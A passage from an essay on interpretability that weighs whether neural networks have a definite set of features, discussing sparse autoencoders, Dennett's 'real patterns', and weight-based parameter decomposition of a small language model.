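The upper limit in the last row comes from Braun and colleagues, who note that a network can't implement more mechanisms than it has parameters. The number of features in an SAE's dictionary isn't limited in this way.

These definitions also require different amounts of evidence. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom, and reaching the top levels requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

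### The realist argument

Realists hold that a network has a definite set of features, which a dictionary can get right or wrong. They can point to three findings that such a set would explain.

Similar latents recur in different models. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models that differed only in their random seed, then trained a dictionary on each. One dictionary had a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fired. The other dictionary had a close match, and the two latents' values had a correlation of 0.91 over about 41 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues don't take a position on whether models are really composed of features, but they think this recurrence suggests that features exist "beyond individual models".

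Both models learned from the same text, so the text alone could explain the match. Arabic script is also an easy case, and Bricken and colleagues say they chose it for that reason. Many rarer latents don't recur even when researchers train two SAEs on the same network.

Changing a latent also tends to have the effect you would expect from its description. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is stronger evidence than recurrence, because SAE training doesn't use the model's output and so doesn't reward latents for having sensible effects on it.

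But a predictable effect doesn't show that a latent is the right unit. A latent that mixes some "bird" into "animal" would also have predictable effects. So would any point on the circle of weekdays, including points that no latent corresponds to. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, even SAEs with nearly random directions edited single facts about as well as fully trained ones.

Dictionary learning sometimes recovers the true features of synthetic data almost perfectly. But researchers built those features into the data, so this success doesn't show that a language model has a definite set of features to find.

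Together, these findings make it hard to believe that latents are arbitrary, but they are much weaker evidence that a complete list of features exists. All three could hold even if a network had some well-defined features and a large remainder that divides equally well in many ways. A true L0 requires a complete list because L0 counts every active feature.

### The instrumental argument

Instrumentalists treat a dictionary as a tool and judge it by its use. Bricken and colleagues call a decomposition useful if people can tell when each latent fires and what it does to later layers, and if the latents account for much of what the layer does. These criteria fit the instrumentalist view because they don't require the dictionary to be unique. Instrumentalists can also point out that the best L0 differs between tasks, and that nobody has found a dictionary for a language model that stays the same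 across sizes and seeds.

The lack of a stable dictionary is weak evidence against a true feature set, because it could have other causes. Two other objections are more serious, at least for anyone considering more than one task.

Some uses of a decomposition, such as monitoring for deception, require it to work on inputs unlike those researchers have studied. Good performance on familiar inputs is limited evidence that it will. If its latents matched the variables the network computes with, we would have more reason to expect it to work on new inputs.

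A strict instrumentalist also can't value an SAE dictionary for what it reveals about the network, as a realist can, and so has no reason to prefer it when simpler tools work better. They often do. In the studies described earlier, adding SAE probes to ordinary methods didn't help on average, and prompting steered models better than SAEs did.

### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a position between these two in "Real Patterns" (1991). Dennett's subject was belief. Attributing beliefs to people predicts their behaviour very well, even if nothing in the brain corresponds neatly to each belief.

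Dennett's main example is a set of six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same process produced all six, printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, with a different amount of noise each time. Listing all 900 dots takes 900 bits. At 1% noise, describing the bars and then correcting the exceptions is much shorter, because the corrections take only about 73 bits. At 25% noise, the corrections take about 730 bits. At 50%, they take all 900, so describing the bars saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than listing the data, whether or not anyone has found that description.

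Two people can see different patterns in the same data. One may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions, and the other a complicated pattern with few. Dennett accepts that both patterns can be real, even if they lead to different predictions, and that there may be no deeper fact about which is correct.

The same reasoning applies to two dictionaries. Suppose activations of 768 numbers vary equally in every direction. A small dictionary uses 20 of its 4,096 latents at a time and leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. A large one uses 48 of 65,536 and leaves 8%. With 7 bits for each latent's value and the Gaussian code from earlier for any remaining error, the description lengths per activation are as follows. (The dictionaries themselves add only a few bits if 100 million activations share them.)

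| Permitted error | No dictionary | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the variance | 667 bits | 319 bits | 901 bits |
| 8% of the variance | 1,399 bits | 1,051 bits | 901 bits |

Both dictionaries shorten the description at the stricter tolerance, so both capture real patterns in Dennett's sense. At the looser tolerance, only the small one does, because the large one uses bits on unwanted detail. On this view, the question of whether the true L0 is 20 or 48 has no answer until someone chooses a tolerance. Two equally good dictionaries from different seeds could also both capture real patterns.

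Not every dictionary counts as real by this standard. One that memorizes the dataset fails once we count the bits needed to describe its directions. An ordinary SAE could fail too, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which shortens the dictionary-free description it is compared with.

One reply to Dennett is that compression is the wrong test of whether a pattern is real. James McAllister (2011), in "What Do Patterns in Empirical Data Tell Us About the Structure of the World?", argues that any dataset contains every possible pattern with some amount of noise, and that the amount of noise is no reason to prefer one pattern over another as evidence about the world. Any dictionary would then be a pattern in the activations. Dennett's test excludes most dictionaries, but a critic can ask why a short description should be a sign of reality and not just of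 convenience.

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross make Dennett's idea stricter. They say a real pattern must support predictions beyond the data already collected, and no simpler real pattern can provide the same information. A dictionary that covers a circle with 24 latents might fail the second condition if a simpler two-dimensional description gives the same predictions. A small and a large dictionary could still both pass if each makes some predictions easier.

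### From activations to weights

Dennett's observers have only the dots, but researchers can also examine a network's weights. Suppose two networks have identical activations at some layer, with "cat" and "car" in perpendicular directions. The next layer reads the two directions separately in the first network but reads only their sum in the second, where it responds the same way to a cat or a car. An SAE trained on the shared activations can't distinguish the networks, even though only the second has weights that combine the two directions into "cat or car".

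Braun and colleagues therefore decompose the weights. They look for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Together, these requirements are meant to give the shortest description of the mechanisms the network uses on each input. A feature is then a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

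If a layer applies a simple linear map, a transcoder can keep improving its sparsity by adding narrower latents. Weight components have to add up to the original matrix, so a method can't add them as freely, which could limit their number. An SAE's latent for Einstein points partly in a physics direction, and Braun and colleagues suggest this may be because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to whatever lies along that direction.

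In a small network that stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, attribution-based parameter decomposition found components that matched the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, though they were about 6% too short. In another, which computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, it found a component for each function. But the number of active components had to be set in advance, which raises the same problem as choosing L0.

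Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed that requirement. They split each weight matrix *W* into rank-one components,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where each component reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes its output along another, $u_c$. A small trained network predicts an importance between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. Training then multiplies each component by a random number between its importance and 1. The output has to stay the same, while a penalty pushes the importances toward zero. A component can therefore have an importance of zero only if the output is the same with the component on, off or partly on.

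The new method recovered the stored features with a cosine similarity of 1.000. On the network with 100 functions, however, the two methods gave different results. The older method had divided the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function, while the new one found 50 components that acted together as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues think the older result was wrong because the number of active components was badly chosen. They had been unsure what the right answer was, even though this was a toy network trained on a known task.

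### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026; web version by Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) presents the most ambitious test so far, adversarial parameter decomposition. Training uses both random settings for the unimportant components and settings that an adversary chooses to change the output as much as possible.

Letting an adversary switch on components marked as unimportant is a strong safeguard against memorization. A decomposition could have a separate component for every input and mark only that one as important. It would reproduce every output perfectly, but the output would be wrong once the adversary switched on some of the other components. The same test penalizes covering a two-dimensional mechanism with many narrow components.

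The team decomposed 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method had room for 38,912 components but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 per token. When the team varied the number of available components from half to four times the main setting, the number used, the sparsity and the reconstruction all stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used more latents when they had larger dictionaries.

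SAE researchers have looked for this kind of plateau in a language model and haven't found one. With a plateau, the researcher doesn't have to choose the dictionary size exactly, but the plateau's height still depends on the penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too weak a penalty on frequently used components gives fewer components, which tend to be polysemantic. The decomposition is also incomplete. When the model ran on just the components with an importance above zero, it predicted text only as well as the original model had after about 12% of its training computation.

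The number of components in use on a given input depends on how strict the test is. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six components on, this rises to 0.895, but it falls below 0.0005 when an adversary can switch the others partly on. A set of 150 components keeps it at 0.443 under the same kind of attack. The original computation uses many more components than the six that suffice to produce the answer.

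There is also no obvious level of strictness to aim for. With 20 steps of optimization, the adversary changed the model's output moderately, with a divergence of 0.83 from the original, but with 320 steps the divergence was 40. Perfect robustness would be too much to ask even of a correct decomposition. Mechanisms in superposition add small amounts of interference that mostly cancel out, and an adversary could change the output by removing only the negative interference and letting the positive part build up. Braun and colleagues do not fully answer how much robustness is enough, but they suggest basing it on the changes researchers actually want to make. Researchers therefore still have to choose a tolerance, now in the form of a limit on the adversary.

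Several other settings remain free:

- The penalty on importance is among the most sensitive. If it is too high, reconstruction is poor, and if it is too low, too many components are active at once.
- The penalty on frequency needs tuning too, and raising it also makes the decomposition sparser.
- The adversary has its own learning rate and number of steps.
- Grouping rank-one components into larger mechanisms requires another coefficient, which the team did not tune carefully.

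Description length doesn't settle these choices, because one argument based on it favors splitting a component and another favors keeping it whole. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the frequency penalty by arguing that a component used more often needs more precise weights. The penalty for a component used *n* times is roughly *n* log₂ *n*, so splitting it into two components used equally often lowers the penalty by about 1 per use. In the codes for SAEs, the same split adds 1 bit per use. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the length of a description of the weights is only a proxy for the simplicity of the computation, and that they have no principled general measure of that simplicity.

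The weights alone may not be enough either. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions and that activations are needed to show which parts the network uses. They pair each component with a latent and switch the component on only when the latent fires. For one matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a language model had to identify which of five examples didn't belong to a component. It succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% with the adversarial method, which is chance level. But they set L0 to 32 and the number of components to 36,864 by hand, so scaling up reintroduced both original choices.

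Even a decomposition that met every demand would give only strong candidates for a network's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues add that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They suggest replacing the nearly yes-or-no importance values with graded ones. A single decomposition could then provide a short description with only the most important components, or a longer one that recovers the model's full performance. This would suit Dennett's view, since each description could be real at its own error rate.
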